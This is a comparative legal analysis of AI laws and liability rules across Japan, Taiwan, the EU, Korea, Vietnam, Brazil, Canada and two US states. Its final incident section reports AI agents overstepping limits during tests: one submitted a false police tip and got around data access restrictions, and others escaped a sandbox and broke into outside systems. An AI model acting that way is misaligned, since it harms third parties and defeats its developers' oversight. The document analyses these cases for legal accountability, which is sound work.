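Unlike the United States, Japan and Taiwan have national laws on AI, but neither law requires companies in general to assess their systems before release. Both are framework laws, which mainly give tasks to the government. Companies' duties come from older laws, from guidance and, in Taiwan, from rules that ministries still have to write.

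### What Japan's Act asks of companies

Japan's parliament passed its AI law in May 2025. The government had still favoured strong regulation in early 2024, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes the law as an "innovation-first" blueprint.

Act No. 53 of 2025, available in English as Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), deals with companies only in Article 7. Under this article, companies that develop, provide or use AI should "endeavor" to use it to become more efficient and create new industries, and they must cooperate with the government's AI measures. The Act has no high-risk class and no penalties. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* notes that many of the Act's provisions address national and local government.

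Article 16 requires the government to analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, consider countermeasures, and give companies guidance and advice. If hiring software kept rejecting older applicants, officials could study the cases and advise the provider to fix the software, but the Act gives them no power to order a fix. They may also struggle to find such cases, because the Act does not require companies to report incidents. The AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs, can only ask companies to cooperate.

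Article 13 requires the government to set guidelines that follow international norms. The AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries first published in April 2024, before the Act, and last revised in March 2026, give more detailed advice. These voluntary guidelines recommend that companies analyse the risks of their particular use of AI, design a way to manage them, and keep improving it. Japan's AI Safety Institute, J-AISI, also lists guidance for particular fields, including local government, farming contracts and AI-equipped defence systems.

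### How the economy ministry interprets liability

Japan's policy is to rely on existing laws and voluntary guidance, and to consider new legal rules only for risks that companies cannot be expected to handle themselves. Much therefore depends on existing liability law, but courts have decided few cases on AI. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) had heard that the resulting uncertainty made companies hesitate to develop or adopt AI, so it issued its *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026), which interprets current law and does not bind the courts.

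Article 709 of Japan's Civil Code bases liability on fault, so the victim must show that the defendant could have foreseen the harm and breached a duty to avoid it. Japan's product liability law, like South Korea's, covers a robot with built-in software but not software on its own.

METI divides AI into two categories by how the deployer uses it. "Assistive" AI supports a person who makes the final decision, so a court examines that person's decision. A lorry driver who follows a route planner onto an obviously unsuitable road is probably at fault. The planner's developer will rarely be liable if it explained what the software cannot check. A court in Fukushima reasoned similarly in 2018, after a driver whose car was scratched by trees on a narrow road sued the makers of the navigation system.

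"Substitutive" AI replaces some human judgement, which leaves no individual decision for a court to examine. METI therefore borrows from Supreme Court rulings on cash machines, which were decided on how carefully the bank had set up and managed the whole system. AI counts as substitutive only if it brings benefits that human involvement would make difficult to achieve, and if it is about as accurate and safe as a reasonable person doing the same work. A deployer that chooses such a system and runs it properly does not have to catch every error. This is fair to the deployer, but if the provider was also careful, the victim of a remaining error may have no fault-based claim against anyone.

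### The warehouse robot

METI's longest example concerns a 300 kg robot that can carry 500 kg of goods around a warehouse at walking speed. The robot collides with an employee of the logistics company that bought it, and METI considers different causes for the collision.

| Cause of the collision | Manufacturer | Logistics company |
|---|---|---|
| A bug makes the robot underestimate its stopping distance | Probably liable for a design defect | Probably not at fault, because it could hardly have prepared for the bug |
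| The company neglects maintenance, and dirt weakens the sensors | Probably not liable if it explained the maintenance and the robot detects weakened sensors | May have breached its duty to keep employees safe |
| The camera AI fails to recognise a worker carrying a stepladder sideways, who suddenly steps into the robot's path | Probably not liable, because the separate emergency stop worked as designed | May have breached its duty, for example by not halting the robots during a disruption |

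A court could judge whether the robot was defective by comparing its accident rate with that of earlier methods, or by asking whether a forklift driver would have avoided the collision. METI considers both comparisons useful but insufficient, because data on such robots are scarce and a forklift is a different machine. Its main test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the accident. In the first case, accidents in the warehouse may have fallen since the robots arrived, but that does not excuse the failure of a basic safety function, because a version without the bug was clearly possible.

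The result is less certain if the bug arrives in an update after delivery. Product liability normally depends on the product's condition at delivery, and METI's experts disagreed about how to apply this to updates. On one view, the new bug counts only if the robot already had a defect at delivery that an update needed to correct. On another, the effects of all updates expected from the start count. Under the narrower view, the employee would have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and the manufacturer would hold most of the evidence. The EU has settled the issue by making manufacturers liable for their own updates.

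In a further variation, the robot has a language model that diagnoses faults. The robot blocks charging because its battery is too hot, but the model misdiagnoses the problem as a faulty sensor and instructs a worker to disable the safeguard. The battery catches fire, which spreads to the company's goods. METI thinks product liability can apply even if the model runs on a separate computer, because the manufacturer supplies the model as part of the robot.

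If workers are meant to rely on the model, a court can compare its advice with an ordinary technician's and would probably find the model defective. If the manual presents the model only as an aid and explains its limits, wrong advice is not in itself a design defect, though letting staff disable the safeguard might be. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to call the model an aid, even when workers on the night shift have no one else to ask.

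### Taiwan's principles and its test for high-risk AI

Taiwan's AI Basic Act took effect on 14 January 2026 and has only 20 articles. Li and Hsiung point out in *AI Watch* that it imposes no obligations on the private sector. Article 4 sets seven principles for the government's promotion of AI, listed in English in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*. AI should contribute to people's welfare and a sustainable environment, remain open to human oversight, be secure against attack, and be fair to all groups. Personal data should be protected, AI output should carry enough information for people to judge its risks, and someone should answer for the results.

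These principles guide the government, so a rejected job applicant probably could not sue a private employer for breaching the fairness principle. Article 19 requires the government to assess the risks of the AI it uses, much as Canada requires its federal departments to do.

For other uses, Article 16 has the digital ministry provide a framework for classifying risks, which the authority for each sector must follow when writing its own rules. The ministry issued the first version, *人工智慧風險分類框架* (2026), on 7 July. It lists 20 types of risk in three groups: technical flaws such as bias, problems in use such as excessive reliance on AI, and effects on society and the environment.

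An authority first lists the AI uses in its sector, then checks each against the 20 types. A use is high-risk if it could seriously harm national security, basic rights, life, property, social order or the environment. The framework's examples of serious harm include credit refusals without explanation or appeal and systematic discrimination in hiring. The authority must ignore how far existing laws or technical safeguards reduce the danger, so the hospital's scan reader could be high-risk even though medical-device law already covers it. South Korea's guideline, by contrast, leaves out many systems whose results a person reviews.

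The authority then chooses its response. It can help an industry write its own code, demand information from companies, require an impact assessment or an outside audit before launch, or restrict the use under existing or new legislation. Assessment before launch is thus one option among several, even for high-risk AI. The authority should also consider what society loses by not using AI.

Taiwan also requires products for high-risk uses to carry clear precautions or warnings. For these uses, Article 17 requires the government to specify who is responsible and on what conditions, and to establish a mechanism for remedy, compensation or insurance. Whether an assessment is required depends on the sector's authority. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires an assessment for high-risk systems but gives victims no right to compensation.

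Article 17 leaves open whether liability requires fault, who finances the scheme and how much victims receive. It exempts research before practical use, but not tests in real conditions. A hospital would be exempt while testing triage software on old records, but not while testing it on arriving emergency patients.

### How far Taiwan's ministries have got

Article 18 gives the government two years, until January 2028, to change laws and measures that conflict with the Act and to fill gaps. In May 2026 the cabinet announced the committee that will oversee this work, but the National Science and Technology Council still had to draft national AI guidelines (Taipei Times, 2026). The digital ministry has set up a testing centre to help authorities identify high-risk uses, according to *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護*, an article on the Act and intellectual property.

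By July, the digital ministry had also published three reports on how AI affects children, human rights and gender equality. Experts ranked deepfakes among the top three risks in each, Taiwan's Central News Agency reports. Some sectors also have their own guidance. In June, the broadcasting regulator advised news programmes to disclose AI-generated content clearly and consistently (Focus Taiwan's *Broadcast media regulator issues guidelines on AI-generated content* (2026)).

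The larger task is to apply the risk framework sector by sector. An authority with 30 AI uses in its field has to make 600 checks, because it must check each use against 20 types of risk. If it cannot tell whether a use could cause serious harm, it may say so and monitor the use instead. An authority with few staff has a reason to say it cannot tell, because a high-risk finding obliges the government to arrange a remedy, compensation or insurance.

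### The argument for relying on existing law

Stanford FSI's *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia* recommends Taiwan's law to other countries in the region. The general argument for a framework law without a duty to assess is that sectoral laws already cover the dangerous uses, rules set early go out of date, and liability gives companies enough reason to be careful.

The premise about sectoral laws is strongest for machines. Japanese workplace-safety law already requires the logistics company to investigate the hazards of its equipment, and the company knows its aisles and shifts better than an AI regulator would. But hiring software has no comparable safety check before sale, and even a strict sectoral law may not suit AI. Liao (2026), a judge at Taiwan's High Court, argues in *醫療領域人工智慧之規範模式選擇* that medical AI often keeps learning after it reaches the market, while the law on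 medical devices and liability is written for products that stay the same. Taiwan's Act at least requires the government to look for such gaps by a deadline, while Japan's Act requires only a general review, with no date.

A legislature can put a basic duty to test in a statute and leave the technical details to decrees and guidelines, as South Korea has done with its general statute. The details go out of date much faster than the duty. A requirement to check hiring software for bias before sale makes as much sense for a language model as for a simple scoring formula. Supporters of flexible rules can point out that guidance is easier to change, and that the EU had to amend its AI Act before the main duties for high-risk systems began. METI also warns that its own analysis may stop being valid as technology develops. But waiting is useful only if the government learns something in the meantime,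 which is harder without incident reports.

The premise about liability is the weakest. Shavell's conditions apply here too, since companies take too little care if they cannot pay for the harm or if victims are unlikely to sue. Japanese victims also have difficulty proving their claims. A court can order a company to produce documents and may accept the victim's account of them if the company refuses, but the company can object that they contain trade secrets. Courts sometimes presume a defect when a product behaves abnormally in ordinary use, but it may be unclear what counts as abnormal for an autonomous robot.

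Causation can be even harder to prove. In one of METI's examples, a company should have used an inspection system that detects 90% of foreign objects, but used one that detects 70%. Out of 100 objects, the weaker system misses 30 and the better one 10. If the better system catches everything the weaker one does, it would have caught 20 of those 30, so the chance that it would have prevented a particular victim's injury is two thirds. That may fall short of the "high degree of probability" that Japanese courts require. If every victim's claim fails for this reason, the company pays nothing for the 20 extra misses.

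In cases of Minamata disease, a form of industrial mercury poisoning, some Japanese courts dealt with a similar problem by awarding damages in proportion to the probability. On that basis, a victim of the inspection system who lost 3 million yen would receive 2 million. METI expects this method to have only limited use for AI. The law is even less settled for AI agents. Kitahama Partners' *AI Blockchain IoT Newsletter* (2026) finds too little discussion of who is responsible if an agent makes a contract its user did not want.

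METI's experts also recognised that litigation may not produce the information needed to make AI safer, because companies may prefer paying to disclosing evidence. They suggested coordinating litigation with other ways of collecting information, such as regulatory supervision. Taiwan could avoid some problems of proof by choosing compulsory insurance under Article 17, but a uniform premium would give careless providers no reason to improve. Insurers that want to charge careless providers more will need evidence of how their systems perform, so providers may have to test before release even if no authority requires it.

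## Three incidents compared across the laws

Insurers may want tests that no authority requires, but an injured person needs to know how a test would affect a claim in court. The effect varies across the eight jurisdictions, partly because their laws differ on which systems need an assessment. The table lists Colorado and California separately because their laws cover different systems.

| | What puts a system in the class | Who decides | Binding assessment before use? | Outside check? | Who compensates first | In force in early December 2026? |
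|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A listed use, or AI in a product that needs outside assessment | Provider; authorities can overrule | Yes | For many products and some biometric systems | Manufacturer, if a defect injures someone or damages property; otherwise whoever was at fault | Assessment from December 2027; new product liability rules from 9 December 2026 |
| South Korea | A listed area and a significant possible effect | Company; ministry confirms on request | Risk plans yes, impact assessment no | Only under sectoral laws | Whoever was at fault; manufacturer for physical products | Yes, with fines suspended except in grave cases |
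| Vietnam | A list of 46 systems | Provider | Yes | For 6 of the 46 | Deployer, even without fault | Compensation yes; assessment deadlines from March 2027 |
| Brazil (Bill 2338) | Twelve listed uses, which authorities can extend | Company; regulator can reclassify | Yes | Not before use | Manufacturer for consumers; for others, a judge chooses the rule | No |
| Canada (federal directive) | Score on a questionnaire | Federal department | Yes | Expert review from Level II | No special rule | Yes |
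| Colorado | Material influence on decisions about credit, jobs and similar matters | Company | No | No | No special rule | From January 2027 |
| California | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations | Developer | Published risk summary | No | No special rule | Yes |
| Japan | No class | – | No | No | Whoever was at fault; manufacturer for physical products | Yes |
| Taiwan | A use that could cause serious harm | Authority for the sector | Only if that authority requires it | Only if that authority requires it | Undecided | Act yes; most sector rules still to come |

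So far, only Vietnam has a compensation rule specifically for its high-risk class of AI. Of the AI rules that apply today, only Canada's directive requires both an assessment and an expert review, and it binds only the federal government. The first two incidents below are therefore set in 2029, when the EU's and Vietnam's duties will have started, while the third has already happened.

### A tumour missed after an update

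Suppose a hospital has used the scan reader since 2025, and the provider updates it in 2029. On 1,000 test scans with tumours, the old version misses 60 and the new one 50. The new version finds 25 tumours that the old one missed, but misses 15 that the old one found. It also misses the patient's tumour, which the old version would have found.

In the EU, if the update is a substantial modification, the software needs a new assessment, the AI Act's requirements will probably apply to it for the first time, and the patient can use the new product liability directive. If the update is minor, the scan reader stays under the 1985 liability rules, which leave it unclear whether software is a product. The provider has good reason to call the update minor, and the patient's lawyer may first have to prove that it was substantial.

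The provider has to report the missed tumour under medical-device law. The patient can sue the provider without proving fault if the new directive applies, but generally has to prove fault to sue the hospital or the radiologist.

Part of the causal link is unusually easy to prove in this case. An expert can run the old version on the stored scan, and if it marks the tumour, the update changed the software's output. The patient still has to show that the radiologist would have acted on the mark and that earlier treatment would have helped.

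The defect is harder to prove because the new version is better overall. A court could hold that the public is entitled to expect an update not to miss tumours that the software used to find, at least without a warning to radiologists. It could also hold that an update with ten fewer misses per thousand meets the public's expectations. The directive does not settle this. It is also unclear whether a court would presume a defect if the provider skipped a required reassessment. The patient would argue that it should, because reassessment exists to find what an update has made worse, but the court might apply the presumption only to requirements for the software itself, such as accuracy.

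A patient in Colorado would rely on ordinary product liability law, because the state's AI law covers access to health care and probably not the accuracy of a diagnosis. The FDA may require a new clearance after a significant change, and the manufacturer must report serious injuries to it. In many states the patient must show that a safer design was feasible. The old version would not qualify, because it misses more tumours, but the patient could propose a program that ran both versions and marked a scan whenever either of them did. That program would have missed only 35 of the 1,000. The provider would reply that it would also give radiologists the false alarms of both versions.

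In South Korea, the scan reader is probably not high-impact unless it is in the highest class of medical devices. Software in the cloud is probably not a product, so the patient would have to prove that the provider or the hospital was careless. The provider would have a strong defence if it had compared the two versions before release and found that the new one missed fewer tumours.

Vietnam's list of high-risk systems omits diagnostic software. If a court nevertheless treated the scan reader as high-risk, the hospital would have to pay once the patient had proved the damage and the causal link, even though the software performs better on average. Vietnam also requires a new assessment when a system changes significantly. If the provider skipped it, the hospital might argue that strict liability no longer applies because the provider broke the law.

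In Japan, it is unsettled whether product liability covers faults introduced by a software update, even when the software is in a physical device and harms a patient.

### Loans refused by a lender's own model

A bank builds a model that decides loan applications without a credit officer. Because of an error, the model treats some changes of address as missed payments, and over two years it refuses 4,000 people the bank would otherwise have accepted. One of them borrows €20,000 elsewhere at 11% instead of 6% and pays about €2,900 more in interest over five years. If the others each lose as much, the total loss is about €11.6 million.

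In the EU, the bank is both provider and deployer, so it must do its own assessment of the model, register it, and complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before using it. In November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for the impact assessment, which deployers will have to use once it is final. The consultation runs until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). If the template had required the bank to explain how it checks its input data, the assessment might have exposed the error with addresses.

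A bank that scores borrowers with a simple formula could argue that it does not use AI, even though borrowers can lose as much through such a formula as through a neural network. Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act provider briefing* (2026) finds that the Commission's guidelines do not clearly separate AI from traditional statistical software, which leaves providers of older decision-support systems unsure whether the Act covers them.

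An error that affects everyone equally is probably not a serious incident under the AI Act, so the bank would not have to report it. If the model refuses recent immigrants more often because they move house more often, the refusals may be indirect discrimination, and the bank might have to report them as a breach of fundamental rights. The bank will notice this pattern only if it compares refusal rates between groups.

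The borrower cannot use the new product liability directive, because it does not cover purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses that its AI agent causes. Data-protection law is more promising, because a false record of a missed payment is inaccurate personal data, and people can claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of that law. The borrower still has to prove the loss. The extra interest is easy to calculate, but any figure for the profits of a bakery that never opened would be mostly guesswork.

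Korean data-protection law gives the borrower a similar claim, which the bank can defeat by proving that it was not at fault. The borrower can also demand an explanation, because the decision was fully automated. Under the AI Basic Act, the bank may have no duties, because it does not provide its model to anyone. Kang, the lawyer who raised this problem, does not think banks should take advantage of it. According to 김, Kang advises companies to check risks from the planning stage, not only in a legal review just before launch.

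Vietnam's rule is the most generous to the borrowers it covers. The bank has to compensate them even if it followed every rule, and the law does not exclude financial loss. But the model counts as high-risk only for loans above a threshold the State Bank sets, so a company refused a large loan may have a much better claim than a family refused a small one. Either would have to prove that it would otherwise have got the loan.

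In Colorado, the bank will have to tell borrowers about the model, explain a refusal, let them correct their data and offer a human review. Correcting the false missed payment may help a borrower more than a lawsuit would, if the explanation mentions that payment. The borrower needs a claim under some other law to recover the extra interest. The assessments in Colorado's repealed Act might not have prevented the error, because they focused on discrimination.

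Brazil's bill would make a lawsuit more practical, because the 4,000 borrowers could sue together and might not bear the burden of proof.

### An agent under test on a stranger's website

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to American government agencies. Among other things, Claude had submitted sensitive forms and got around data access restrictions. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and the cases much less severe than earlier ones in which its models had breached other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

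On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was classed as spam and never reached investigators. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, almost twelve weeks later. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

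#### Does the EU AI Act cover tests before release?

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, in the text published by ETO AGORA, excludes from the Act research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they reach the market or go into service. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Recital 25, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, confirms both points.

The exception fits some incidents better than others. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes real-world testing as temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval, to gather data and verify conformity. An unplanned escape hardly fits that description. Deliberately sending a model to live web pages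 comes closer, though the owners of those pages had not agreed to take part.

A developer would also have difficulty relying on the exclusion for the false tip, because this was not a pre-release test of the model. Anthropic had released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025. It could still argue that it was using the model to develop something new, such as an agent not yet on sale.

Even if the exclusion does not apply, the Act imposes few duties. Its detailed rules on real-world testing (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 60*) cover high-risk systems, and an agent that fills in forms on random websites has no high-risk purpose. The remaining duty, to assess and reduce systemic risks, applies only to the most powerful general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

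The Commission interprets this duty broadly. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), it says the duty runs from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model's retirement. It also told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this answer does not provide enough legal certainty.

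Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, reads the exclusion as covering work before any deployment and ending when a company starts using the system internally, although it considers the position of general-purpose models uncertain. Anthropic's report covers both evaluations and internal use, so on this reading the Act might apply to some of the report's cases but not to others that look much the same to the owner of the website.

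The first ruling may come from an investigation. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Formal proceedings over the earlier break-ins could open in December 2026 or January 2027, with a possible fine of 3% of annual sales. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers such research. The wording of Article 2(8) supports them for a model that nobody outside the company can use yet, and amending the Act would be safer than interpreting it broadly.

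#### Does an unreleased product escape product liability?

The EU directive gives manufacturers a defence if the product never reached the market. Soares cites the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori, who points out that a manufacturer can also argue that the product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Gori asks whether an AI company should only have to show that it did not want the accident, or whether somebody should examine what it did to prevent one.

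The defence is much weaker for a model that is already on sale, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. But even if the directive applied in Philadelphia, it would not help the police there, because it does not cover wasted police time.

#### Who must report, and whom the victim can sue

The developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A tip that ends up as spam is not a serious incident. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Commission therefore seems to think the duty can apply to accidents during tests.

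The website's owner may have a stricter deadline than the developer. If an agent reaches personal data, the owner normally has 72 hours to notify the data-protection authority, whether or not the attacker was human. Under the EU's cybersecurity rules, operators of important services must send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that these periods start when the victim becomes aware of the breach. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack only after Hugging Face disclosed it, so a developer's duty to report may achieve little unless the developer also monitors its tests.

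Suppose the tip had named a neighbour, the police had searched the neighbour's home, and the neighbour had lost a job as a result. An AI agent is not a legal person, so the neighbour would have to sue the company that ran the test, and in most places would have to prove fault. The neighbour would have to show that the company could have foreseen the agent submitting a form, and that a reasonable precaution, such as testing on copies of websites, would have prevented it. The law firm HSF Kramer expects the outcome of such disputes to depend on the record of which safeguards were in place and why. The company holds that record, and the EU's withdrawn AI Liability Directive would not have forced the company to disclose it, because the directive's disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems.

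A court might instead treat the agent like an employee, whose employer has to pay for wrongs committed at work even if the employer knew nothing about them. HSF Kramer notes that no court has tested this for AI. Criminal law is less suitable because the main British offence of computer misuse requires a person to intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised, and here no person had that intention.

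American law is no clearer. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt existing law covers agents that act on their own. Colorado's AI law does not apply, because the agent made no decision about anyone's credit, job or housing. California's law on frontier models covers only the largest ones, and a false tip falls far short of the catastrophic harm it addresses. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties such as the neighbour to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

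In South Korea, an agent that fills in forms does not fall within any of the high-impact areas, and a company that tests it internally is not providing it to anyone. The neighbour would have to prove fault under the Civil Act. Vietnam's strict liability rule would help the neighbour only if the agent counts as high-risk. The Vietnamese law's hacking clause covers people who take over an AI system, so it would not apply to an agent that gets into someone else's system.

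### What the laws kept from the EU model and what they dropped

South Korea, Vietnam and Brazil follow the EU's basic method. The law lists sensitive uses, the company decides whether its system is on the list, and a listed system needs risk management, human oversight and records. Colorado's repealed Act worked similarly. Canada's directive replaces the company's judgement with a score, while Taiwan leaves the decision to the authority for each sector.

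The outside check was the easiest part to drop, and the EU itself requires one for few systems other than regulated products. In November 2026, campaigners and researchers complained in an open letter that even the EU's most demanding duties, those for the largest models, rely on what providers report about themselves. Uuk reports that they want the EU to be able to verify details such as the compute used and test results. The complaint applies even more strongly to countries with fewer inspectors.

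In South Korea and Vietnam, human review can also remove many systems from the class. If the bank that refused the loans added a credit officer who spent 30 seconds on each file, it could argue in both countries, but not in the EU, that its model was no longer in the class.

The refused loans and the false tip also show a weakness that these laws inherited from product law. Their duties usually begin when a company supplies a system to someone else, but a bank that uses its own model internally, or a developer still testing an agent, can affect strangers without supplying anything. EU law covers the bank but does not clearly cover the developer. Jahangir reports that scientific advisers want stronger oversight of models that companies in Europe develop for internal use.

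### What an assessment is worth in court

Passing an assessment protects the defendant most in the United States, but only if the assessment was the FDA's full approval, which most diagnostic software does not need. Colorado's repealed Act would also have protected companies that assessed their own systems, though only against the attorney general.

In the EU, a provider remains liable for a defect even if its system passed the safety assessment before release. This is the better rule for software that changes, since a certificate issued in 2025 is poor evidence that a version released in 2029 is safe.

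Where liability depends on fault, as it mostly does in South Korea and Japan, a passed test is evidence of care. How much it should count depends on who ran the test and what data they used. A judge has good reason to trust a test that an outside laboratory ran on scans from the defendant's own hospitals, and much less to trust a checklist that the provider filled in itself.

Vietnam's rule has a different effect. For the provider, passing the assessment can mean that the hospital pays for the accident.

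A failed or skipped assessment helps the claimant most clearly in the EU, where a breach of a safety requirement can lead a court to presume a defect. In South Korea, a missing risk plan is only one piece of evidence of negligence. In Vietnam, a provider's breach supports a claim against the provider but may complicate the claim against the hospital.

These rules affect how willingly companies test. Suppose the scan reader's provider wonders whether the software works less well with one make of scanner. If it tests for this and finds a problem, a judge may see the result. If it doesn't test, a court in a country with voluntary assessment has no document to order it to disclose. A provider with a duty to test can't benefit from not testing, because failing to test is itself a breach. Voluntary assessment is therefore least effective with the companies that have the most reason to suspect a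 problem.

Even if a bank skipped its fundamental rights assessment, a borrower still has to prove causation by showing that the model caused the refusal and that the bank would otherwise have granted the loan. The EU's presumption after a breach covers only the defect, not causation, and it does not apply to refused loans. Italy's draft decree would let a court presume the causal link after a breach of the AI Act, which would help the borrower more than any rule now in force in the EU.
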